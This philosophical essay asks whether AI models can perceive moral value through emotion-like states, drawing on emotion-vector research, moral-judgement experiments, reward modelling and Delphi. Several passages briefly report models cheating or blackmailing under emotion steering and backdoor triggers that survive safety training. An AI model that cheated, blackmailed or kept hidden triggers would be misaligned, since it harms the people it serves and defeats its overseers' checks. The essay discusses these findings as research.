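1. A fuzz-buster's beep could just as well have represented the absence of radar.
2. If emotions represent value only by tracking it, the feeling of disgust could just as well have represented beauty.
3. But disgust, because of how it feels, seems naturally suited to presenting things as bad.
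4. So tracking does not fully explain how emotions represent value.

Ballard uses this to challenge the perceptual theory in general. If emotions are perceptions of value, the theory should explain why each feeling suits its value, and he argues that it is hard to see how it could.

A natural reply is that disgust suits bad things because it makes people draw back from them. Ballard answers by imagining emotionally inverted creatures, for whom the feeling of disgust presents things as beautiful. The example requires that a feeling can be separated from its usual motivation. In support, he points out that readers pity Anna Karenina without being moved to help her, and cites evidence that liking a thing and wanting it depend on separate systems. These cases show that a feeling can occur without its usual motivation, but they do less to show that it could occur with the opposite one, so a defender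 of the reply could still resist the example.

Emotion vectors are an unusually clear example of arbitrary signs. Reversing two vectors changes neither their lengths nor their dot product, so the angle between them stays the same. If engineers reversed all 171 of Claude's emotion vectors, joy would still be close to delight and far from panic. If they also reversed how the rest of the network responded to the vectors, the model would behave exactly as before. The vectors have more structure than a beep, but that structure doesn't determine which end of it is good.

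A tracking theorist can say that human feelings are just as arbitrary, and seem natural only because people are used to them. On that view, a vector could represent injustice as well as Ruth's indignation does. If Ballard is right, Ruth's feeling contributes something that an unfelt state might lack. He discusses the possibility that feelings represent value somewhat as pictures represent things, in which case a feeling's character would help determine what it is about.

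Even so, an unfelt state might be able to represent injustice. Ballard grants that people can represent the same value without the feeling, as they do whenever they merely believe that something is good or bad. But an unfelt state might lack the way an emotion presents value, on which Döring and others base their claims about justification. Milona says that perceptualism analyzes only conscious emotions that someone is currently having. It therefore doesn't cover a reliable but unfelt detector of injustice, although the other three conditions still apply to one.

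### Accuracy and fittingness

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, denies that emotion representations can be accurate in the way beliefs can. She starts from four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for deciding whether a language model really represents something as true:

- *Accuracy*: the representation is reliably correct where the model should be expected to get things right.
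- *Coherence*: it is consistent, and doesn't change when someone rephrases the question.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- *Use*: it affects what the model does in the appropriate way.

Emotion vectors best meet the criterion of use, since steering with them changes how often a model cheats or blackmails someone. Zare considers coherence only partly established, because nobody has systematically tested whether the vectors stay consistent when the text is rephrased. She thinks accuracy has no direct analogue, because there is no fact for an emotion representation to be correct about. The closest analogue is appropriateness, which she regards as normative.

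Her standard of appropriateness comes from Aristotle, for whom virtue includes feeling the right things towards the right objects, at the right times and in the right way. This is a standard for character, and she thinks an artificial system could have character only if it met three further conditions. First, it needs embodied stakes, meaning that some of its internal variables affect whether it can keep operating. A robot's battery charge is one example, because the robot stops when the battery is empty, even if it can ignore a sentence saying that the charge is low. Second, it needs continuity over time, so that past episodes change how it evaluates things and aren't just recorded in a log. Third, it needs an integrated self-model, a stable organisation of its capacities, history and commitments that a new prompt can't just replace. In her view, current language models lack these conditions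 or meet them only weakly.

A perceptualist will reply that the missing standard is fittingness, which Tappolet regards as a kind of accuracy. For instance, whether a dose of painkiller could kill someone is a fairly firm fact, so researchers can check whether a model's "afraid" vector rises with the danger. People would find it harder to agree on a list of unjust acts, but the same difficulty arises for moral beliefs. Zare herself says that once people have specified the right responses to a range of situations, researchers could measure how far a system's states are from producing them.

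Aristotle's standard also requires more than fittingness. Ruth's indignation could be fitting and still last too long for her own good. An emotion can also be fitting in a creature without a character. The sparrow's fear of the cat is fitting, though the sparrow presumably has no commitments and no idea of its own history. Continuity and a self-model therefore seem unnecessary for perceiving value, even if Zare is right that virtue requires them.

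The objection about embodied stakes is harder to dismiss. Emotions depend on what a person cares about, and it isn't obvious that a language model cares about anything. Ruth was indignant on the junior's behalf, so a model might need only concern for others. It is unclear whether a trained tendency to protect users counts as such concern. Zare would want to know whether the tendency persists when the rewards and evaluators change.

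Researchers also have to determine whose emotion a vector represents before they can assess whether it is correct. Suppose a model reads about Ruth's fear of flying and its "afraid" vector becomes active. If the vector represents Ruth's fear, it is accurate, because she is afraid. But if it is the model's own fear of the plane, it is unfitting, because the plane is safe.

### Emotion and moral verdicts in language models

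Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, argues that a machine with general intelligence could be angry without feeling anything. He thinks that anger requires a judgement, and that people's ability to regulate their emotions shows that it doesn't require a feeling or bodily changes. He says rage does require a feeling, so he doesn't think a machine could have it. Even if Vaidya is right, anger of this kind would not meet the third condition. The machine would have to judge that Colin had wronged someone in order to be angry with him, so its anger could not be its evidence for that judgement.

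The third condition requires a state that can influence the model's verdicts without being one of them. Two recent studies measured how emotion affects such verdicts. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took narrators' accounts of moral situations and added an emotion, such as joy or remorse at buying a pedigree puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter. Seven models rated how acceptable the conduct was, from 1 to 7. Ratings from Qwen-3-8B, a small model, changed the most, rising by an average of 1.21 points with positive emotions and falling by 1.15 with negative ones. Ratings from the much more capable GPT-5.1 rose by only 0.12 and fell by only 0.24. Four people who rated 100 of the situations showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

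These emotions were the narrator's, so the models may only have been treating them as information about him. The models judged conduct more acceptable when he felt remorse and less acceptable when he felt relief. We might expect this if they took remorse as a sign that he knew he had done wrong, which a reader can infer without feeling any remorse.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) addressed the question more directly by steering a model, which means changing its internal activity. They induced emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, either this way or through the prompt. The model reasoned calmly about what a frightened person would do when the prompt told it to be afraid, but its reasoning itself sounded frightened when the researchers steered it towards fear.

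Disgust made the model condemn moral transgressions more harshly with both methods, and the model still condemned acts more severely the more harmful they were. Anger made it recommend heavier punishments in legal cases. But when the researchers steered it towards anger, it gave more to people on welfare, whereas angry people give less. Tak and colleagues suggest that their vector may have mixed personal anger with moral outrage. Across their tasks, steering had smaller and less reliable effects than prompting.

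This is the most direct evidence that emotion representations can influence a model's moral verdicts. However, as in the disgust experiments, the emotions were unrelated to the cases, so their influence would make the verdicts less trustworthy. Unrelated disgust also seems to have little or no effect on people's verdicts, so the model may have learned a popular idea about disgust rather than a feature of human judgement.

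A changed verdict is also not evidence of affect in particular. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that steering a model with directions corresponding to changes in a scenario's context also shifted its moral preferences. Tak and colleagues found that their model's verdict moved in the same direction as the emotion. To show that the two are independent, an experiment has to find them in conflict.

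### Recalcitrance in an AI

An AI would have a recalcitrant emotion if it had an affective state that persisted and guided its actions against its reasoned judgment. People can have recalcitrant emotions without acting on them, as Ruth does when she boards the plane. In a model, though, an effect on action helps show that the state does more than represent a concept.

A model can also act against its stated verdict for other reasons. Zare mentions experiments that trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and the habit survived later safety training. Such a habit is a hidden cause of behaviour, but it need not present anything as bad or unjust. A model may also be representing a character's emotion. If it writes a story about a nervous flyer who knows that flying is safe, its "afraid" vector may stay active because the character is still afraid.

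An experiment could separate these possibilities as follows:

1. An AI assistant helps to run a simulated office. It receives a complaint that Colin humiliated a junior, and its "indignant" vector becomes active when it processes his name.
2. It then receives proof that the two were rehearsing a sketch. It reasons about the proof and concludes that Colin did nothing wrong.
3. Later, it has to give a place on a training course to Colin or to an equally good candidate. In other runs there is no complaint, or the complaint is about the other candidate.
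4. Researchers repeat the choice while suppressing the "indignant" vector, and again while suppressing random directions of the same size.
5. They also vary whether anyone in the office is still angry with Colin.

Suppose that the complaint makes the assistant choose Colin less often, even though it still says that he is innocent. The three explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | The vector when everyone in the office is calm | Colin's chances when researchers suppress the vector |
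|---|---|---|
| A recalcitrant emotion | Stays active at his name | Recover |
| A hidden cause | May or may not stay active | Stay low |
| A character's emotion | Falls | Recover only if that character's anger was behind the choice |

The researchers need the random directions because any disturbance might change the assistant's choices. They should also suppress a general direction for disapproval. If this helped Colin just as much, and the assistant also thought less of his spelling, its state would look more like a bad mood than indignation.

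The order of events inside the model matters too, since Müller thinks awareness of a value comes before the emotion. Researchers could suppress the model's representation of wrongdoing when the complaint first arrives and see whether the "indignant" vector still becomes active. If it doesn't, the vector probably depends on an evaluation the model has already made.

Zare recommends comparing the system with one that behaves the same way for a different reason. In this experiment, the comparison could be an assistant whose prompt instructs it to hold a grudge. If the measurements couldn't distinguish the two, they would not be evidence of a lasting emotional state. The assistant being tested might also be imitating people who bear grudges, since its training text is full of them. Apertus-8B, one of the models van der Ben and colleagues studied, would be useful here because its training data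 and code are public, so researchers could search the data for similar stories.

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, and the search for a lasting emotional state in Claude found none. Claude did cheat while sounding composed when researchers steered it toward "desperate", but this doesn't count. The researchers induced that state, so it wasn't a response to the situation that persisted after the model reached its verdict.

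A recalcitrant state in this experiment would also be mistaken, because Colin is innocent. A version modelled on Huckleberry Finn would be a better test of access to value. Researchers could give the assistant a clever argument that it is fine to cheat a vulnerable customer, wait until it agrees, and see whether some affective state still holds it back. Such a state might be correcting a bad judgement.

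### Would the assistant's beliefs be justified?

A reliabilist would want to know whether the "indignant" vector makes the assistant's moral verdicts more accurate. Researchers could test this by comparing the assistant's accuracy on an agreed set of cases with the vector intact and with it suppressed. If suppressing the vector reduced accuracy on unjust acts more than suppressing random directions did, the vector would seem to be part of a reliable process. Neither Tak and colleagues nor Saim and Jiang ran this test.

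Saim and Jiang measured how easily an irrelevant emotion can overturn a correct verdict. They used groups of similar claims, some reasonable and some not. For example, it is reasonable to expect one's boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. After the researchers added an emotion to the text, the models rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 3 to 20 per cent of groups. The rate was highest for Llama-3.1-8B and 3 or 4 per cent for GPT-5.1. The results give some reason to distrust small models, but they concern emotions in the text, not the models' own states.

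The source of a high success rate would also matter. If researchers turned up the "indignant" vector whenever the assistant read about a real injustice, its verdicts might be excellent, but it would be like Carter's Tim, whose emotions are accurate only because a demon triggers them. Researchers should also change the names in each case to check for racial bias, since a vector that responds more strongly to an act by a black man than to the same act by a white man has Graham's problem.

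For a dogmatist, Colin's conduct must *seem* unjust to the assistant, and it is hard to tell whether anything seems any way to a language model. Other internalists require the assistant to have some access to its reasons, and a model that can't tell when it is indignant is poorly placed to offer its indignation as a reason. Zare cites experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Some advanced models could sometimes report the concept, but not reliably.

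Researchers could at least test how the assistant responds to defeaters by steering it towards indignation, truthfully telling it so, and seeing whether it gives its first verdict less weight. Tak and colleagues cite a study in which anger influenced people's verdicts less when they expected to have to account for them. But Tak and colleagues also found that written reasoning can make a model more vulnerable to steering, because the model finds arguments for the verdict that the induced emotion favours. If the assistant still condemned Colin after learning where its indignation came from, even a dogmatist would say that the indignation no longer justified its belief.

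## How does educating the emotions compare with training a model?

People aren't born with reliable indignation either. Ruth had to learn when to feel it, and on Carter's account the skill can be her own even if her father taught it to her. If training resembles this kind of education in the right ways, it might give an AI a similar skill.

### Habituation

The classic account of how people learn to feel the right things is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thought people are born able to become virtuous but do so only through habit, just as they learn to build by building and to play the lyre by playing it.

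Suppose that Ruth, aged six, joins in when her classmates laugh at a boy who stammers. Her education might go like this:

1. Her father tells her to stop laughing and let the boy finish. She obeys to please her father, though she still finds the stammer funny.
2. This happens many times. Her father praises her when she is patient, and tells her how the boy must feel.
3. She starts to enjoy talking to the boy, and it upsets her when the others laugh.
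4. She begins to notice, without any help, when someone is making another person feel small.

For Aristotle, the third step separates virtue from obedience. Someone who gives up a pleasure and resents it isn't yet temperate, and a good upbringing teaches people to take pleasure and pain in the right things. Jacobs (2023) connects such training with the fourth step. People need both trained desires and fluency in ethical concepts to recognise what matters in a situation, so Ruth's father has to talk to her as well as correct her. A perceptualist can add that Ruth's distress at the laughter is how she becomes aware that it is cruel.

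Aristotle thinks people can become just by doing just acts, even though it may seem that only a just person could do them. He points out that someone who doesn't know grammar can still write a grammatical sentence, by luck or because another person told her what to write. Similarly, Ruth can do what a kind person would do without yet being kind. To act *as* a kind person does, she has to know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a settled character.

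Aristotle also points out that practice produces bad lyre players as well as good ones. Gerald probably learnt his indignation at servants much as Ruth learnt to be bothered by the laughter.

### Why rules are not enough

Aristotle thought that in ethics, as in medicine and navigation, no set of precepts settles what to do in particular cases. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) develops this into the claim that virtue cannot be codified. A kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require of her, and McDowell calls this sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity". If she tried to write down what she knows as a set of rules, she would eventually meet a case where applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. For example, kindness usually involves sparing people's feelings, but sometimes another person's rights matter more, and she has to be able to tell when.

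McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against one another. When courage requires her to stay despite danger, what she sees in the situation *silences* the danger, so that it gives her no reason to leave, not even an outweighed one.

McDowell uses an example of Wittgenstein's to challenge the suggestion that Ruth's father taught her a rule that neither of them can state. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil correctly writes every number up to 1,000. He then writes 1,004 and 1,008, thinking he is doing the same as before. His earlier answers fitted both the teacher's rule and whatever he was actually doing, so no number of correct answers could have ruled out a later difference. Following Stanley Cavell, McDowell says that people agree on how to continue because they share a form of life, which includes their sense of what is similar, funny or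 outrageous. Given this background, a few examples are enough to teach a pupil to go on to new cases. The pupil's success would be even harder to explain if it depended on guessing a hidden formula from those examples.

*Virtues and rules* objects that people often reach their best judgements by applying principles, as when someone breaks a promise because of an emergency, and that it is very unlikely anyone could judge well without them. McDowell can accept that principles help, but someone still has to recognise which emergencies are serious enough, and a further principle about emergencies would raise the same question.

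### Affect as a learning system

In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), Peter Railton proposes how experience could train such a sensitivity. He draws on neuroscience to argue that affect is a flexible learning system that keeps updating a person's sense of what is good and bad around her. He therefore rejects the view that emotional intuitions are fixed reactions to particular triggers.

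The updating works by prediction error. An animal compares what happens with what it expected, and adjusts. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, describes a rat that runs down one arm of a maze and doesn't hear the click of the food tray. Activity in its mental map spreads to the other arm, and the rat turns back. Children may learn about people in a similar way. If Ruth expects a joke to amuse the boy and he cries, the next joke of that kind will seem less funny to her. Because this learning depends partly on what happens to people, Railton thinks it can take a child beyond the norms of her community.

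Railton's evidence includes experiments in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another get in the climber's way, and preferred the helper. This finding now looks doubtful, since a large replication by Lucca and colleagues in 2024 found no such preference. But Railton's general account of learning doesn't depend on this finding.

A good learning system can still produce bad moral judgments. Greene (2017) replies to Railton that even well-trained intuitions will often fail in cases where people disagree, where moral philosophy is most needed. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* adds that philosophers can't rely on an intuition just because a sophisticated process produced it. Prediction error corrects a person's expectations, but it will correct her sense of what matters only if she already cares how things turn out for other people. Gerald,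 for instance, may correctly predict that a rebuke will humiliate his servant and still not mind. Railton thinks that signs of caring about others appear in infants at around nine or ten months.

### Reward models

Developers of language models can't write down exactly what makes an answer good either, so they often teach by comparison:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. Developers collect many such choices.
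2. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score, so that the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

The second step typically uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

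P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

This is the logistic function of *d*. Suppose a manager's joke hurt a junior colleague, and the manager wants help replying to him. Answer A is an apology, and answer B is an instruction to toughen up. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, then *d* is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability that a person will prefer A is 1/1.37, or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 per cent.

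If the person chooses A, training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If she chooses B, training pushes them closer together, nearly three times as strongly, because the reward model had given that choice a probability of only 27 per cent. This is learning from prediction error, as in Railton's account, but the error is in predicting which answer a person would choose, not how the junior felt when he read the reply.

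Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. The scores therefore rank answers but don't show whether any of them is acceptable, whereas Ruth's indignation presents Colin's conduct as unjust, not merely as worse than something else. The formula also can't distinguish doubt from disagreement. If 73 people in 100 choose A, the best-fitting difference is about 1, whether the other 27 were careless or had a moral objection.

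### Delphi

Researchers can also train a model directly on moral verdicts. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took a language model with some training in common sense and trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, made mostly by educated white people in the United States. The resulting model, Delphi, takes context into account. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

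Delphi matched people's verdicts on 92.8 per cent of the examples it hadn't seen. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, matched 79.5 per cent. The comparison favours Delphi, because the test examples came from the same collection as its training data. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent after the researchers put some examples in its prompt. The figures measure agreement with the people who supplied the verdicts, so a Delphi that learnt from Gerald's friends could score just as well.

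*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public sent Delphi more than four million queries. Visitors soon found its weaknesses. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated $15 million as an acceptable sum to spend on Christmas presents for one's children, but not $15 billion. Visitors also easily got racist and sexist verdicts from it.

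Some of the trouble came from the data, which *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticises for mixing moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's outputs included the judgements that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, and that you shouldn't drink coffee if you are Mormon. Jiang and colleagues included social conventions deliberately, because they doubt that conventions and moral norms can be coherently distinguished. That may justify including rules of etiquette, but it doesn't make advice about allergies a moral judgement.

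Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi with about 8,000 statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right. It rejected 1.3 per cent of them overall, but roughly 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. It also called eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find it offensive.

### Newer systems

Developers now mostly train general-purpose models, and they publish only part of how they do it. Many still use human comparisons, and some apply the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. Developers also write down principles, in documents that Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec. In one method, a model criticises and rewrites its answers using such principles, and a model, rather than a person, compares answers. In another, developers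 train a model to reason about a written policy before it answers.

A model has to interpret a principle such as "be tactful" using what it learnt from human writing. Giving a model principles therefore differs from the codification that McDowell thought impossible, though the two may look alike. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules.

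### Who corrects the learner

Ruth's father corrected her, but so did the boy, whose face showed her how the laughter affected him. A person who compares two answers to train a model usually sees only text, and the answer will rarely affect her. The reward model then predicts her choice, so if people like her prefer flattery, flattering answers will score well. Parents can reward the wrong things too, but a child also meets people her parents didn't choose, and some of them will object to how she treats them.

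Training on tasks with checkable results does not depend on approval in this way. A computer program runs or fails regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Moral questions cannot be checked like this, so developers have to rely on the judgements of people, or of models that learnt from people.

### Whether anything is at stake

Aristotle's method of educating the emotions works through pleasure and pain. A language model's reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the network, and calling it a reward doesn't show that the model enjoys it. Post-training also seems to have changed Claude's general tone more than its reactions to particular situations, which is unlike learning to be pained by cruelty.

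Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that artificial agents without consciousness would differ from people in their moral status and affect. Semler thinks people should keep certain decisions for themselves, for reasons of relationships and responsibility. Zare's view that character requires embodied stakes supports the same conclusion.

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, thinks an AI could do without human feelings by modelling what people want and feel, and giving their goals weight for their own sake when it compares possible actions. He points out that governments and universities can make commitments and keep to norms without a unified consciousness. His view is plausible for recognising harms and keeping agreements, but it does less to show that a model could meet Aristotle's standard. Researchers would still have to find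 out whether the model gives people's goals weight for their own sake or only because such answers scored well in training. Parents face the same question about a well-behaved six-year-old, but they can expect her to grow out of wanting praise, as most children partly do.

### Unfamiliar cases

McDowell's pupil learns from a handful of examples, whereas Delphi had 1.7 million. Most of these made little difference, since Delphi scored 86.9 per cent when trained on only 0.1 per cent of them, fewer than 2,000. It needed so few because the underlying model had already learnt from an enormous body of text, which seems to have given it some of what a shared form of life gives the pupil.

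Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations of varying complexity to test how Delphi handled added context. Its verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's, and 74.5 per cent of the time they also moved by the right amount. So a model can extend a moral concept to new cases without being given a formula.

Delphi's mistakes, however, were often ones that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues mention the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs", where they say a person can weigh the benefit of the jobs against the vast harm. McDowell would say that a decent person doesn't weigh them, because the genocide silences any reason the jobs would otherwise give. On either account, Delphi had learnt that creating jobs is good without learning when that stops mattering. As a remedy, the researchers combined Delphi with ten explicit moral rules, such as a rule against killing.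 These rules can catch errors like this one, though they may not capture everything a kind person knows.

### Correcting the teachers

Railton notes that three- and four-year-olds will question a rule from someone in authority if they think it is unfair or causes needless harm. Ruth might one day tell her father that he is unkind to waiters. She would be using a sensitivity he helped to give her, and she could point to a waiter's face as evidence.

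Delphi's data contained some material for criticism of this kind. When Jiang and colleagues changed statements such as "poor people have the right to own property" to say that poor people *should* have it, Delphi's rejections fell from 1.3 to 0.2 per cent. It had apparently learnt that people hold ideals their world doesn't meet, but it didn't use those ideals to revise its other verdicts. The researchers revised them by collecting new judgements on queries Delphi had got wrong and training an improved version, which rejected 0.7 per cent of the original statements.

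Within a conversation, newer models can usually supply some good objections to a developer's principles if a user asks for them, but training makes it harder for such objections to last. When raters dislike an answer that is wiser than their own view, they give it a low score, and the next adjustment makes the model less likely to repeat it. A child whose parents punish her for objecting may also stop saying what she thinks, but she can go on thinking it and can act on it when she leaves home. A model can correct its teachers most easily where their views are inconsistent, because it can show them that one of their judgments conflicts with a principle they accept.

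### Graff and the moral community

Joris Graff doubts that artificial systems can learn morality as people do. His doctoral thesis, summarised in Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, draws on Wittgenstein to argue that people can make moral choices because they belong to a moral community, where they learn from one another and hold one another responsible. AI systems don't fully belong to this community, so he argues that we should be cautious about handing them moral decisions.

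Ruth learnt from her father's example because she already shared many of his reactions and could see what he meant. A model has only the record of such reactions, so it may agree with people about every case in its training and then diverge on new ones, as the pupil in McDowell's example does at 1,000. Delphi's trouble with genocide and jobs looks like this kind of divergence.

The best reply is that trained models now do much of what the argument implies they can't. Given a description of Ruth's meeting, a current model can identify what was wrong with Colin's conduct, recognise that a rehearsal would change the verdict, and answer someone who thinks the junior should have laughed it off. It can also object to a user's plans and revise its view when given a good reason. Railton draws a parallel with language. A system can translate a line about the snows of yesteryear well without feeling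 nostalgic. Likewise, a model may learn people's sense of which things are alike from their writing, without having lived as they do.

The reply shows that a learner needs less of a shared life than Wittgenstein's readers might have expected, but not that a model belongs to the community in Graff's full sense. If Ruth wrongs someone, she can feel guilty, apologise and lose a friend, and her fear of doing so again may make her more careful. A model can write an apology, but it is unclear whether anything comparable happens to it.

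Graff's argument is therefore better taken as a reason for caution, as the university's summary presents it, than as proof that a model can't judge well. Graff has designed a framework in which an AI uses fixed moral rules and learns from people how much weight each rule has in a given situation. McDowell would add that past agreement doesn't guarantee future agreement between people either. But Ruth shares a human nature and an upbringing with her colleagues, which gives them some reason to expect that she will judge as they would in a case none of them has discussed. With a model, they have to rely mainly on its record, and the pupil went wrong after 1,000 despite a perfect record until then.

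## Can an AI learn moral value at second hand?

Suppose that nothing ever seems unjust to an AI, and its "indignant" vector only helps it predict what indignant people will write. It might still know that Colin acted wrongly, because people who can recognise injustice have written a lot about it. Its access to value would then be derivative, meaning that it would depend on someone else's sensitivity to value.

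### A colour-blind man with a spectrometer

Omar works with Ruth and can't tell red from green. He wants to know the colour of Colin's tie, and he has three ways to find out:

1. He can ask Ruth, who tells him it is red.
2. He can point a spectrometer at it, which measures how much light the tie reflects at each wavelength. The reading is only a curve, so Omar has already calibrated the device by measuring thousands of objects and noting what people with ordinary sight call them.
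3. He can study how people use colour words and work out what they are responding to. He might learn that their eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, and that they misjudge the colours of clothes under orange street lamps.

An AI could learn about value in similar ways. It could accept people's testimony about right and wrong. Developers could calibrate its judgments against people's reactions. Or it could infer from the pattern of those reactions what people are responding to and when those reactions are mistaken.

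Asking Ruth is quick, but Omar learns only about things she has looked at, and he can't tell when she is mistaken. The spectrometer works on a tie that nobody has seen, but if everyone who helped calibrate it was wearing tinted glasses, it will repeat their mistakes. As a theorist, Omar can correct some of these mistakes if he has a way to recognise them. He can recognise the ones caused by street lamps, because people change their minds when they see the same clothes in daylight.

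Omar can't identify colours from physics alone, because he also needs to know how people see them. Two ties can look exactly alike while reflecting quite different mixtures of light, and he couldn't tell from the curves alone that both are red. Similarly, an AI may need to know what makes people angry before it can group offences together.

The AI is worse off than Omar in one respect. His spectrometer measures the tie itself, but an AI that reads about Ruth's meeting has only a description. Whoever wrote it chose to mention the mocking voice and the red face, and had probably already decided what to think of Colin.

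Whether an AI can be right about value by matching people's reactions depends on what value is. If a thing is red just because it looks red to people with ordinary sight in daylight, a device that always matches their judgments can't be wrong about what is red. If injustice depended on people's emotional responses in the same way, a model that perfectly predicted their responses under good conditions would be right about what is unjust. But if values are objective, as Tappolet thinks, those responses are only evidence, and everyone could be mistaken.

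### Moral testimony

Many philosophers think it is odd to take someone's word about right and wrong, though nobody minds if Omar takes Ruth's word about a tie. In an example from *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, Melanie asks Maggie for her position on eating meat but not for her arguments. Maggie says it is wrong, and Melanie adopts the same belief. Sarah McGrath treats it as given that Melanie's deference is problematic in a way that ordinary deference is not.

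McGrath thinks the suspicion of moral deference is a puzzle for moral realists. If there are moral facts, it is hard to see why people shouldn't defer to experts about them, as they do about medicine. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* replies that moral deference looks suspicious because it is deference to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If so, an AI with no access of its own to moral value has little reason to hesitate, because the people it defers to are better placed to judge than it is.

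Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains the oddity differently. She accepts that Melanie could come to *know* that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she would not understand why. For Hills, understanding why an act is wrong consists of six abilities. Applied to Colin, they are the abilities to:

- follow someone else's explanation of why he acted wrongly;
- explain it in one's own words;
- conclude from the reasons that he acted wrongly;
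- draw the right conclusion about a similar act from similar reasons;
- give the right reasons when told that he acted wrongly;
- give the right reasons when told that a similar act was wrong.

Hills compares these abilities to know-how, which people usually acquire by practice. She thinks the abilities matter partly because a good person acts for the reasons that make an act right. If a shopkeeper gives the correct change only because someone told him to, he does the right thing, but in her view his action has no moral worth.

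Hills leaves open the possibility that some people should accept moral testimony. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but recognises only egregious cases. When women he knows call a man sexist and he can't see why, he should probably believe them. An AI with good evidence that its own moral judgement is poor would be in Peter's position.

A language model may have more than testimony. Current models can explain verdicts like the one on Colin, so they seem to have several of the abilities Hills describes. In a later paper also titled *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives her first-hand knowledge. Ruth's father was propagating his knowledge when he taught her to notice cruelty for herself. Training a model on many cases, with practice at explaining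 them, looks more like propagation than like telling it that eating meat is wrong.

*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-personal experience matters to moral understanding. A model could in principle have all six abilities without ever having been humiliated. Hills would apparently have to say that such a model understood what was wrong with humiliating the junior, while her critic could say it was missing something. But the abilities have to be dependable, and a model that explains Colin's case well may fail when someone words it differently.

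### What a majority can and cannot correct

An AI can consult far more people than Melanie did. Suppose that five people judge whether an act is wrong. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, and the probability of this is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The first term covers the ten ways exactly three people can be right, the second covers the five ways exactly four can be right, and the last covers the case where all five are right. So a majority of five is right about 84 per cent of the time, although no member is right more than 70 per cent of the time.

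Now suppose everyone in the group shares a prejudice that makes them wrong about the same one case in five. On the other cases, each person is right 87.5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, so each person is still right 70 per cent of the time overall.

| Number of judges (invented example) | Majority right if all errors are independent | Majority right if they share the prejudice |
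|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

When the judges share the prejudice, adding more of them cannot raise the group's accuracy above 80 per cent. The group is also unanimous in every case the prejudice affects, so anyone who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will trust it most where it is always wrong. If judges make independent errors but are each wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. For example, if each of five people is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 32 per cent of the time.

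Training a reward model on many people's choices can average out the effects of one rater's bad mood or careless click, but not those of a prejudice that the raters share. Consulting several language models may not help much either, because developers train them on much of the same text.

### What the training data record

A model's training text contains, at best, Ruth's email about the meeting, not her indignation. She may have toned down the feeling because Colin's manager would read the email, or exaggerated it for a friend. People also write more about what outrages them than about what they find acceptable, and someone who was mildly uneasy about Colin's joke probably wrote nothing.

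People who write are also not a random sample. Gerald's friends may have left diaries and letters to newspapers, while his servants left very little. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) points out that language models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use in their data, so the views of people who write a lot are likely to count for more. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a recent study that found that models tend to overestimate the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimate those of others.

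Deliberately collecting judgements avoids some of these problems but requires someone to choose the judges. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system trained on one medical ethicist's verdicts about cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. At best it predicted what that ethicist would have said, and because it needed a definite answer to each case, it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

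Newer models can learn from people who disagree, but they may misrepresent how much those people disagree. In the Moral Machine study, people around the world said whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come close to people's overall preferences but exaggerate them, making them almost all-or-nothing. If 60 people in 100 would spare the passengers, a model that always spares them agrees with the majority but does not reflect how divided people are.

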